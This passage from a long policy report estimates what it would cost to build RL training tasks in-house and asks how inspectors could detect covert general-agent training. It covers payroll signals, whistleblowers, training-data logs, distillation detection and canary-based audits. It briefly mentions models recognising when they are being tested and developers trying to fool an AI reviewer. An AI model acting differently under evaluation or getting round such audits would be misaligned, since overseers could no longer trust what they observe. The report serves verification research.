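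Adding the labour brings this to about $240 million a year. Buying 100,000 tasks at the reported prices would cost between $20 million and $200 million. Building in-house would therefore cost somewhat more than buying even at the top of that range, though the developer would own all the results and might use some of them for many years.

Mercor's spending suggests that the allowance for computing may be too small. The company says it spends three times as much on running AI models as on salaries, according to TrustList's *Mercor raises $750 million at a $20 billion valuation*. "Salaries" presumably covers its own employees but not its contractors. If the same ratio applied to the 100 engineers, running models would cost $150 million instead of $17 million, and the total would be about $370 million.

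### Comparison with computing budgets

A leading developer could easily afford this. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026, roughly double the 2025 figure. The $240 million would be about 1.3% of that. Even at 600,000 tasks a year, the $1.03 billion of labour would be 5.4%.

OpenAI's 2025 accounts contain a similar number that measures something else. The Energy Mag's *OpenAI’s Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026) cites audited figures of about $34 billion in total spending, including about $19 billion for all research and development, staff included. By either measure, a task-writing operation of this size would be a small part of the company's spending. OpenAI now expects to spend $665 billion on training and running models through 2030, according to The Decoder's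 *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*.

Anthropic has grown so fast that its 2025 budget is a poor guide to its current spending. Epoch AI estimates that it spent $4.1 billion on training that year, out of total expenses of about $9.7 billion, so $240 million would have been nearly 6% of its training budget. In the first half of 2026, it spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure, almost four times as much as a year earlier. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) takes this figure from Anthropic's IPO filing. The figure probably includes the cost of serving customers.

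The same filing shows that Anthropic's spending plans are much larger. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives the planned total in its title, while *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. The two figures may cover different contracts. Mowshowitz also calculates that Anthropic has $131 billion on hand, enough to pay for the illustrative operation for more than 500 years.

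*Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* estimates that developers spent about 3.1 times as much on data labelling in 2024 as on the computing used to train their released models, but that training is only a small part of their research computing. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing that year, of which about $500 million, or 10%, went on the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and other research. If 10% were typical of the industry, labelling would have cost about 31% as much as research computing.

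That is still a large share, and a developer replacing all its human data would notice the expense. But the estimate shows labelling costs growing 88-fold in a single year, probably because its 2023 figures missed much of the spending. It also covers all labelling, and fully replacing environments and tasks would involve only part of that.

Training on the 100,000 tasks would cost $240 million at Mechanize's rate, the same as making them, or between $1 million and $100 million at Redwood's rates. An in-house operation could therefore cost more than the training runs that use its tasks and still be a small part of the developer's total budget.

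### A timetable for building the workforce

Redwood Research pointed out that money can't remove the delay. A budget of $1 billion would buy 10 million environments at $100 each or 100,000 at $10,000 each, but a developer that relied on human labour would need time to reach that level of spending.

Mercor's growth is the best public evidence of how fast an organisation can add expert labour. Judging by the payments and hourly rates on its website, it had the equivalent of about 4,100 full-time workers in January 2026 and 7,700 in November, so it added roughly 360 a month. At that rate, a team of 950 would take less than three months to assemble.

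A developer hiring for itself would almost certainly be slower than Mercor. TrustList reports that Mercor says it has more than five million experts in its network, and Mercor can fill a project with people who work a few hours a week. A developer would start with far fewer contacts, and the professionals it hired on salary would usually have to leave another job. If it hired at a quarter to half of Mercor's speed, hiring 950 people would take five to eleven months.

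Some tasks would be ready much sooner. OpenSWE produced 45,320 coding environments in two weeks, and Redwood tentatively guesses that engineers need a few days to create a good new type of environment. The first experts could start writing professional tasks within weeks, since Handshake's bankers needed only a day of training on rubrics. Learning which drafts are reliable would take longer, because the developer has to train models on the tasks before it can find all the weak graders.

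The following timetable combines this evidence with some guesswork. It assumes that the leading developer and the state each want 100,000 tasks a year and that the smaller developer wants 10,000.

| Stage | Leading developer | Smaller developer | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruit the experts | 5–11 months | 3–6 months | 3–9 months |
| First usable professional tasks | 1–3 months | 2–4 months | 4–8 months |
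| Full output at reliable quality | 9–14 months | 6–12 months | 12–24 months |
| Start replacing mastered tasks | From about month 8 | Later, if its model is weaker | From about month 8, if its model is near the frontier |

All the times are counted from the decision to stop buying, so the stages overlap. The smaller developer can reach full output first because it needs only 95 experts. The state's figures are the least certain because nobody has described a state doing this.

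During the build-up, the developer would have fewer new tasks than it wanted. If a leading developer hired 950 people at a steady pace over ten months, they would produce about 42,000 tasks in that time, compared with 83,000 from a full team. It could also use tasks it already owned. The best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro more than tripled in eight months, which gives a rough idea of how quickly moderately hard tasks stop being useful. The developer's old tasks might do so at about the time its own team became productive, or a few months earlier.

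Kourabi and Patel say that experts' contracts typically last at least three months, so a developer that stopped buying could still receive work for a while. An inspector could therefore see old orders being filled after the developer had begun replacing its vendors.

Meta suspended its work with Mercor, a major supplier, after a security breach in March 2026 and had not resumed it by July, according to 茄子. Meta released its most capable models in October, so the suspension evidently didn't stop its work. But this is weak evidence about doing without vendors altogether, because Meta owns a large part of Scale AI and may have bought from other vendors in the meantime.

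The developer must also keep producing tasks after the team reaches full size. If half of the tasks wear out in eight months, keeping 100,000 useful tasks available requires adding about 75,000 a year. The developer therefore needs most of the 950 experts indefinitely, and will need more if the tasks become longer.

### How a leading developer would manage

A leading developer could start most easily because it already has the engineers, software and users the work requires. The cost is small relative to its budget. A company with several thousand employees could take on another thousand, though managing them well would be harder.

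The main disadvantage for a leading developer would be falling behind its rivals. If they kept buying from vendors while it spent a year building a team, they would have more professional tasks and a wider choice of fields. A narrow-tool rule that applied to everyone would reduce this disadvantage, because competitors would also have to give up open purchases. The developer would still have trouble matching the long specialist tasks, which could need more than 3,000 full-time experts instead of 950.

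### How a smaller developer would manage

A smaller developer needs less of everything, but fixed costs make up a larger share of its total. Labour for ten thousand tasks would cost $17 million, twenty engineers $10 million, and testing the drafts just under $2 million, for a total of about $29 million. Buying the same number of tasks would cost $2 million to $20 million at reported prices. A company whose contracts are worth $300,000 to $500,000 a quarter would spend many times as much on full replacement as it spends now.

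Full replacement may not require 10,000 tasks, since the corporate law training run that Foody described used only 1,800. At the illustrative rate of 17 hours per task, 17 people could produce that many in a year for about $3 million. Foody also writes that companies can start from a capable open model and train it further with a fraction of a leading developer's resources. He sells the data for doing so, but the results from public environments support his claim.

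Some small teams have caught up quickly. Lambert, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), wrote that many Chinese companies took only six months to roughly match the best open models, and that some began work on their own models only after DeepSeek's success. They could learn from published methods and other companies' open models, as any smaller developer could today.

It is less clear whether Z.ai managed without vendors. Kourabi and Patel believe that Surge sold it environments, and that these played a large part in improving its GLM-4.6 model. Lambert expected Z.ai to join the best-known Chinese developers, so six months is a plausible time for a smaller developer to build a competitive model, but Z.ai's example doesn't prove that one could do so with only its own tasks.

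### How a state would manage

A state can assign people to write tasks, whereas a company would have to recruit them. At $40 an hour, the labour in the illustrative case would cost about $69 million. The work those people left undone in hospitals and ministries would be a greater loss.

Secrecy would make full replacement harder. About 950 people would have to know something about the programme if the experts worked full-time, and almost 9,000 if they kept their ordinary jobs and gave four hours a week for 48 weeks a year. Part-time experts would cover more specialities and keep their knowledge current, but thousands more people could leak what they know. A state that chose the smaller, full-time group would probably wait longer for security checks.

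The state could tell the experts very little about why they were writing the tasks. That would protect the secret, but task writers who can't see the model's attempts don't know which tasks are difficult for it, so the state would reject more of their drafts. If the rejection rate rose from 30% to 50%, the work would take 1,330 full-time people instead of 950.

An AI agent kept secret would also have few users for the state to learn from. The state could test the agent in its own ministries and get useful feedback on government work, but it would learn little about how private banks or shops operate. Its experts might write tasks that the model learned to pass without becoming much more useful. A state that worked through an existing company could avoid much of this problem, because the company would have ordinary customers and experienced staff.

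Little is publicly known about such arrangements, and China is an example. Lambert writes in Interconnects that he heard many references to government interest or help when he visited Chinese developers, but learned too little to say how large the help was. He suspects that local governments mainly remove red tape, and he saw no sign that the country's top leaders influenced technical decisions about the models. He does not describe anything like hospitals or ministries supplying experts to write tasks.

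A state that wanted a general agent, but not necessarily the best one, could start with a much smaller programme. It could download an open model, use public coding tasks and assign 95 experts to write 10,000 professional tasks in a year. Even if half the drafts were rejected, it would need only about 133 experts.

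## Signals that remain when environments are not bought

A developer that makes all its own environments and tasks still has to pay the people who write them, run large numbers of sandboxes and train a model on the results. These activities leave residual signals, which are evidence of agent training that exists even when no vendor has an invoice.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance with an international ban on some kinds of AI research, from rewards for whistleblowers to software that reviews a company's code. Monitoring purchases of RL environments is not among them. Scher mentions environments only as an example of data that companies should keep from spreading. The paper does propose using financial intelligence, but to detect hiring and AI chip rentals.

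Writers who do discuss environment sales have mostly wanted to restrict them. An article in Lawfare about stopping American sales to Chinese developers reports that, by one industry count, four American companies have more than 75% of the market. An inspector with access to those companies' records could see most of the trade and establish fairly quickly that a developer had bought little or nothing from them, but it would be harder to decide what that means.

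### What a lack of purchases proves

Suppose an inspector monitors 1,000 developers under a narrow-tool rule, and 50 of them (5%) are secretly training general agents. Of those 50 violators, 60% buy no environments or tasks. Of the 950 developers that obey the rule, 40% buy none. These percentages are invented, but they show how the evidence adds up. Bayes' theorem gives the odds of a violation after the inspector has seen the evidence:

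$$\frac{P(V \mid E)}{P(C \mid E)} = \frac{P(V)}{P(C)} \times \frac{P(E \mid V)}{P(E \mid C)}$$

Here $V$ means that a developer is violating the rule, $C$ means that it is complying, and $E$ is the evidence. The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. For a lack of purchases, it is 0.6 divided by 0.4, or 1.5. This raises the odds of a violation from 5:95 to 7.5:95, a probability of 7.3%.

Now suppose the inspector looks for a second, independent signal that is five times as likely at a violator as at a compliant developer (for example, 50% versus 10%).

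| What the inspector finds | Violators | Compliant developers | Probability of a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50 | 950 | 5% |
| No purchases | 30 | 380 | 7.3% |
| No purchases, second signal present | 15 | 38 | 28% |
| No purchases, second signal absent | 15 | 342 | 4.2% |

Even at 28%, 38 of the 53 developers under suspicion are innocent. That is enough to justify an inspection, but not a penalty.

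The 40% figure might be right for large AI developers, most of which buy something. It would be far too low for makers of X-ray software and other narrow tools, which have little reason to buy office tasks. If 95% of compliant developers bought none, the likelihood ratio would be 0.63, and a lack of purchases would reduce the probability of a violation to 3.2%. An inspector therefore learns more from a regular buyer that suddenly stops than from a company that never bought, although the buyer may have stopped for ordinary commercial reasons.

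Another signal with a likelihood ratio of five would raise the probability from 28% to 66%, but only if it were independent of the first. Many signals are correlated. For example, a company with a popular new product hires more people and orders more servers at the same time, so an inspector who finds both learns little more than from finding one.

### Payrolls, acquisitions, servers and downloads

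Ordinary business records could still provide several signals. None seems to have a measured error rate, so it is unclear whether any would reach the likelihood ratio of five in the example.

| Signal | What produces it | Who could observe it | Innocent activity that looks the same | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring and payroll | Experts and engineers who write and check tasks | Tax authorities, banks, readers of job notices | Experts labelling data for a permitted tool | Job notices reveal environment teams at OpenAI and Anthropic |
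| Acquisitions | Buying firms for their private code or business records | Company registries, insolvency courts, sellers | Buying a firm for its staff or product | Outside reports of such deals |
| Ordinary processors | Sandboxes for rollouts | Cloud companies, server suppliers | Web hosting, software testing, serving customers | Developers' descriptions of their own systems |
| Downloads of public suites | Copying tasks and containers | The websites that host them | Academic research, testing a permitted model | Very little |

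The most useful evidence an inspector could find in payroll records is a mismatch between a company's staff and its product. A maker of X-ray software needs radiologists, but it would have trouble explaining why it employs 30 former bankers. A company with a broader range of products could explain this more easily.

Tracking AI researchers would miss most task writers. Scher estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people are relevant to frontier AI development, which is few enough to track. But task writers are bankers, doctors, accountants and students, and almost none of them would be on such a list. If a state borrowed doctors from its own hospitals, they could even stay on the same payroll. This signal may also fade as models do more of the drafting and checking.

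The inspector would learn most about an acquisition from what the buyer did next. If the buyer closed the product, let the staff go and kept the repositories, it probably wanted the code, though not necessarily for training. Small deals often fall below the size at which a buyer must notify a competition authority, so the inspector might hear about one only from the seller.

Orders for ordinary processors are probably a weak signal, because sandboxes need few of them. Suppose a developer trains on 100,000 tasks a year, with the 320 rollouts per task that Erdil and colleagues assumed, and each rollout occupies a sandbox for two hours. The developer would need 64 million sandbox-hours a year, or about 7,300 sandboxes running at once. If one server can hold 50 sandboxes, that requires fewer than 150 servers. Full desktop environments might require ten times as many. Many banks and web-hosting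 companies own that much equipment, and so would an AI company with a lawful product and many customers.

Most proposals for monitoring computing concern AI chips. Scher suggests that software could classify what those chips are doing from their power use and memory traffic, but warns that most realistic research bans would be hard to enforce this way. A rule that allowed only narrow tools would be hard to enforce this way too, since a developer could also use RL to train a permitted tool. An inspector allowed into the data centre would do better to ask what was in the sandboxes.

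Downloads are slightly different because their size can be informative. A student might fetch a few dozen coding tasks, while a developer preparing a training run might want most of the 135,000 containers that Prime Intellect stores. But a company that sells tests of coding agents might want them too. A developer also needs to download a suite only once, and many did so long before anyone proposed a narrow-tool rule. The host's log may record an account and a network address, but not who used them or what that person did with the files.

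### People who know about the work

Staff and contractors have already revealed a good deal about developers' work, including Meta's recording of its employees and OpenAI's Project Stagecraft, without any formal programme to encourage them. None of them were admitting to a crime, and people who risked prison would presumably say less, but they would also be harder to recruit. Scher guesses that criminal penalties would cut total effort on frontier AI research to 1–10% of its earlier level, but calls this figure speculative.

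Verification studies generally rank whistleblowing among the easier measures to set up. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates both whistleblower programmes and interviews as highly feasible within a year. Scher's model is the American securities regulator's programme, which pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher also suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers in authoritarian countries and to their families. These ratings cover how easily governments could start such programmes, but not how many violations the programmes would uncover.

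Someone is much more likely to report a large operation than a small one. If each person involved had a 0.1% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one report that year would be 61% with the 950 full-time experts that a leading developer might need, and 9% with 95. The 0.1% is invented, and people who work together influence one another, so these figures only illustrate how much lower the chance of exposure is in a small programme.

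Many people involved may not know they have anything to report. A doctor who writes tasks about billing may think, perhaps correctly, that they are for testing a permitted tool. An inspector would also receive mistaken reports from people who had seen lawful testing, and perhaps malicious ones from people with a grievance.

Interviews can help, because an employee can describe forbidden work without knowing it is forbidden. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that staff could unintentionally reveal a violation, but warns that they could also reveal trade secrets, and suggests limiting the questions to a narrow, agreed subject. That seems workable for a narrow-tool rule. An inspector could ask which applications and professions an employee had written tasks for, without needing to know how the developer trained its model. If the employees of an X-ray company mentioned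 customer records, legal contracts and expense claims, the inspector would have learned much the same as from a vendor's order book.

The Chemical Weapons Convention provides a precedent for such interviews, giving inspectors the right to question staff at the sites they visit. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes holding the interviews in neutral places with guarantees of privacy and safety. Interviewees can still lie, and a task writer may know little about what happened to a finished task.

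Intelligence agencies could look for projects whose staff nobody has identified. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* prefers to leave this to individual states, which have decades of experience, because an international agency with the power to spy would create new risks for its members. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, expects a determined intelligence service to notice a large effort with many researchers and AI chips. It is less confident that one would notice a project with only a few researchers and commonly available hardware.

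Scher considers whistleblowers and intelligence gathering the best methods for finding covert projects. Another of the 28 methods is the international search warrant, which could be useful because researchers tend to write down their ideas and results. An environment team would leave even more written records, including instructions, rejected drafts and rubrics. But governments can be reluctant to use such powers. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member state can demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another, but none ever has.

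### Inspecting the training data

The most direct evidence is the training material. Scher proposes that developers log their training data and let inspectors review it, and mentions restricting the subjects that the data may cover. A restriction on subjects would suit a narrow-tool rule. If a company's permitted product reads X-rays, the company would need to explain rollouts in which its model edits spreadsheets and answers customers' emails. It might say that it used those tasks only as a test. Inspectors could use complete training logs to check whether the scores from those tasks ever changed the model's weights.

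The inspector might not have to see everything. Scher suggests that an AI system could review code, experiment logs and documents, then report only apparent violations. It could look for simulated office applications without revealing how a developer's algorithm worked. A developer might try to fool the system, and the inspector would also have to make sure that it reviewed the right files every time.

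Proving that the logs are complete is harder. A developer could show an inspector a lawful set of X-ray tasks and train on something else. Scher cites work from 2023 on proving that particular data produced a particular model, but says these methods need more research before inspectors can use them. RL probably makes this proof harder, because the model generates most of the text it trains on. An inspector would need the environments and graders as well as the instructions to reproduce a run.

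Scher also describes some simpler measures. Inspectors could work full-time inside a company, as they have at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Companies could keep records of meetings, code changes and computing jobs, and hand over whatever an inspector asked for. Five or more employees from different departments could sign statements that no forbidden work was going on. Scher thinks such statements would be cheap but ineffective against a highly competent violator.

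All of this depends on the inspector knowing where the training takes place. Secret data centres are the hardest problem in Scher's analysis, and agent training can fit into a small one. Prime Intellect and NVIDIA needed only 128 processors for about 11 hours to train their office-automation model. They started from a model that was already capable, but a violator could download one too. Inspecting declared data centres is therefore much better at catching an established company than a state with a hidden site.

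### Asking another company's model to write the tasks

A developer without a strong model of its own may use a competitor's model to write environments, tasks and graders. The competitor then has a record of the requests, which puts it in much the same position as a vendor, except that it may not know who the customer is.

The best evidence that a company can detect such use comes from efforts to stop distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes campaigns in which DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Any one request could look innocent, but Anthropic noticed when hundreds of coordinated accounts sent tens of thousands of similar requests aimed at the same narrow ability.

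Anthropic compared internet addresses, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure to identify the developers. Some of DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in synchronised patterns. The metadata on Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot employees. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the resulting model. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Other companies that had seen the same behaviour on their own platforms confirmed some of the findings.

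Some of this activity was directly related to RL. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against rubrics. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published seven months later, gives more examples. Alibaba used Claude to help develop its RL environments. Z.ai, which the report calls Zhipu, had Claude write tasks, solutions and tests. Xiaomi had Claude reconstruct programmers' working environments from records of their sessions with Xiaomi's own models. An inspector could learn a great deal about a developer's agent training from logs of such activity.

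The September report covers seven Chinese developers and attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Internazionale's news report *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). Anthropic competes with these companies and supports export controls on chips, so it has an interest in the matter. Three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accuse five of the seven developers, along with StepFun, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026).

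The agencies also allege that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. If so, K3 is weaker evidence that a developer can build a strong agent without outside help, even if Moonshot bought hardly any environments.

The NSA, CISA and the FBI recommend that AI companies look for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage, and for single subscriptions with enough traffic for a whole company. They also recommend that model providers, cloud companies and resellers compare their records, because the campaigns spread their requests across many services. An inspector would need to compare records in the same way to follow a developer that used several models.

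Anthropic may not be as good at detecting task writing as it was at detecting the campaigns it caught, because writing tasks requires far fewer requests. The model calls used to produce Nebius's installation recipes, for example, cost about $1,900, an ordinary bill for a business customer. Academics, test makers and environment vendors also send similar requests for lawful reasons. Anthropic's reports describe only the campaigns it found, so readers cannot tell from them how many it missed.

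The signal disappears if a developer uses its own model, as the leading American developers can, or runs a downloaded model on its own computers. It is most useful against a developer whose model is well behind the best and that wants harder tasks than an open model can write.

Providers can also try to mark their models' outputs so that a model trained on them will carry a trace. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) notes that methods for detecting distillation often depend on a watermark the provider added in advance. Xu and Robey (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, improve on this by choosing words that a copying model will learn from in a detectable way. Their method worked on mathematics, dialogue and programming, even when they did not know the copying model's design.

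A fingerprint like this probably wouldn't reveal who had written an RL task. The fingerprint works because the second model learns to imitate the first one's text. If Claude writes a task and a grader, another model can train on its own attempts at that task without imitating Claude's text.

### What the finished model shows

An inspector with access to a finished model can test whether it does the work of a general agent. If an X-ray tool can also reconcile accounts and update customer records, it may break a narrow-tool rule whether its developer bought the training environments or built them. Testing the model has an advantage over every other remaining signal because the rule is about the model itself.

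The result is weaker evidence of how the model got those skills. An X-ray reader built from an open model may inherit the original maker's agent training. The inspector could check this by giving both models the same tests, since a large improvement over the original would suggest further training. But narrow training can also improve other skills, as Chi and colleagues' spreadsheet training did.

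Scher includes tests for unexplained gains in ability among the 28 methods but says they can only show that further investigation is needed. Models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, and researchers can't predict well how much a given amount of training should improve a model. The tests also fail completely if the inspector doesn't know the model exists. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* makes a similar point about models that a company keeps secret and uses only internally.

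An inspector might also try to find out which tasks a model trained on. *WildTrace* (Zhang, Liu and Wei, 2026) tested 12 methods for doing this. The researchers trained an open seven-billion-parameter model on more than 2.5 million examples in three stages, ending with RL on 170,000 prompts. At each stage, they held back some examples at random and checked whether the methods could tell these from examples the model had seen.

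Each result is an AUC, the probability that a method gives a randomly chosen training example a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen unseen one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1. The best method averaged 0.529 overall. It averaged about 0.58 after imitation training and 0.49 after RL, where it was no better than guessing.

RL is hard to detect because it rewards a model for succeeding and doesn't require it to reproduce any particular text. *From Representation to Readout* (2026) also found, in a smaller experiment with 64 test questions among 640 RL prompts, that imitation training on such questions left a far stronger trace than RL did.

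In *WildTrace*, two methods for detecting RL training data averaged 0.504 and 0.509, though earlier results had looked more promising. The first method comes from *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025), which also introduced a test designed for RL. The second, from *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (2026), looks for prompts to which a model keeps giving similarly structured answers.

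Zhang and colleagues explain why small experiments can mislead. In one comparison, a method averaged 0.80 on a model trained on 10,000 examples but 0.50 when the training set grew to 100,000. A method can also appear to work merely because the two groups of examples differ. When the researchers compared programming examples with general questions, a method reached 0.908 although the model had trained on neither group.

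*LaRA* (2026) looks for traces of training in a model's internal representations, which requires access to its weights. One of its tests compares the model's training problems with problems from a 2026 mathematics competition. The two sets may differ for reasons unrelated to training, so the test could have the weakness Zhang and colleagues describe.

Even perfect versions of these methods would be of limited use against in-house building, because each one tests whether a model has seen a given example. An inspector has copies of public tasks but not of tasks that a developer wrote in secret, so the methods could at best show that the developer had trained on a public suite.

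Another approach is to plant something in the training data and look for its effect later. Chen, Yuan and Kairouz (*Behavioral Canaries*, 2026) developed such a method at Google to check whether a company was breaking its promises by using customers' documents for RL. The auditor opens an account, uploads documents that contain a rare marker, and asks questions about them. The auditor also tells the model to include an odd string of capital letters when it sees the marker, and gives slightly better feedback when the model complies. If the company trains on these sessions with the documents included, the model should become slightly more likely to produce the string whenever the marker appears.

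The auditor doesn't wait for the model to write the string. Many companies let customers see the probability a model assigns to each piece of text, so the auditor can calculate

$$s = \text{average of } \left[\log p(m \mid d_{\text{marked}}) - \log p(m \mid d_{\text{plain}})\right]$$

where $m$ is the string, and $d_{\text{marked}}$ and $d_{\text{plain}}$ are versions of the same document with and without the marker. For a model that trained on the documents, the average was about 0.08 in a question-answering experiment. That means the marker made the string roughly 8% more likely. The effect on the reward model, which learns from the feedback and scores answers during training, was six times as large, so most of it was lost before it reached the finished model.

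Chen and colleagues trained 100 models, half with the documents and half without. The audit flagged 67% of the models trained with the documents when the threshold was set to flag 10% of the others. Its AUC was 0.756. A second experiment, on summarising meetings, gave similar results. An older method, which plants a random string and checks whether the model has memorised it, did no better than guessing.

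At those rates, an accusation has a likelihood ratio of 6.7, higher than in the Bayesian example. If half of all companies were guilty, as in the experiment, 87% of accusations would be correct, but that falls to 26% if only 5% were guilty. The 67% detection rate is also uncertain. Its interval runs from 33% to 77%, and at the low end, with 5% of companies guilty, only 15% of accusations would be correct. The audit caught about as many guilty models with a much stricter threshold, which would make an accusation far more convincing, but 50 innocent models are too few to measure a false-alarm rate of 1%.

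The method has other limits. The planted sessions made up 1% of the training data, and the effect weakened at 0.5% and almost vanished at 0.1%. Companies filter and sample their data before training, so an auditor might have to submit many more sessions to reach 1%. Chen and colleagues tested only models with about 1.5 and 2 billion parameters. Without access to the model's probabilities, an auditor would have to collect many answers and count how often the string appeared.

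An inspector enforcing a narrow-tool rule could in principle plant examples of an odd behaviour in anything a developer takes from outside, including sessions with its users, and then test the developer's models for that behaviour. Planting them in public environment suites would be harder to justify, because any lawful model trained on those suites might pick up the behaviour too, and a positive result would show only that the developer had used the suite. If a developer wrote all its own tasks and didn't use its users' sessions, the audit would find nothing, however many agents the developer trained.
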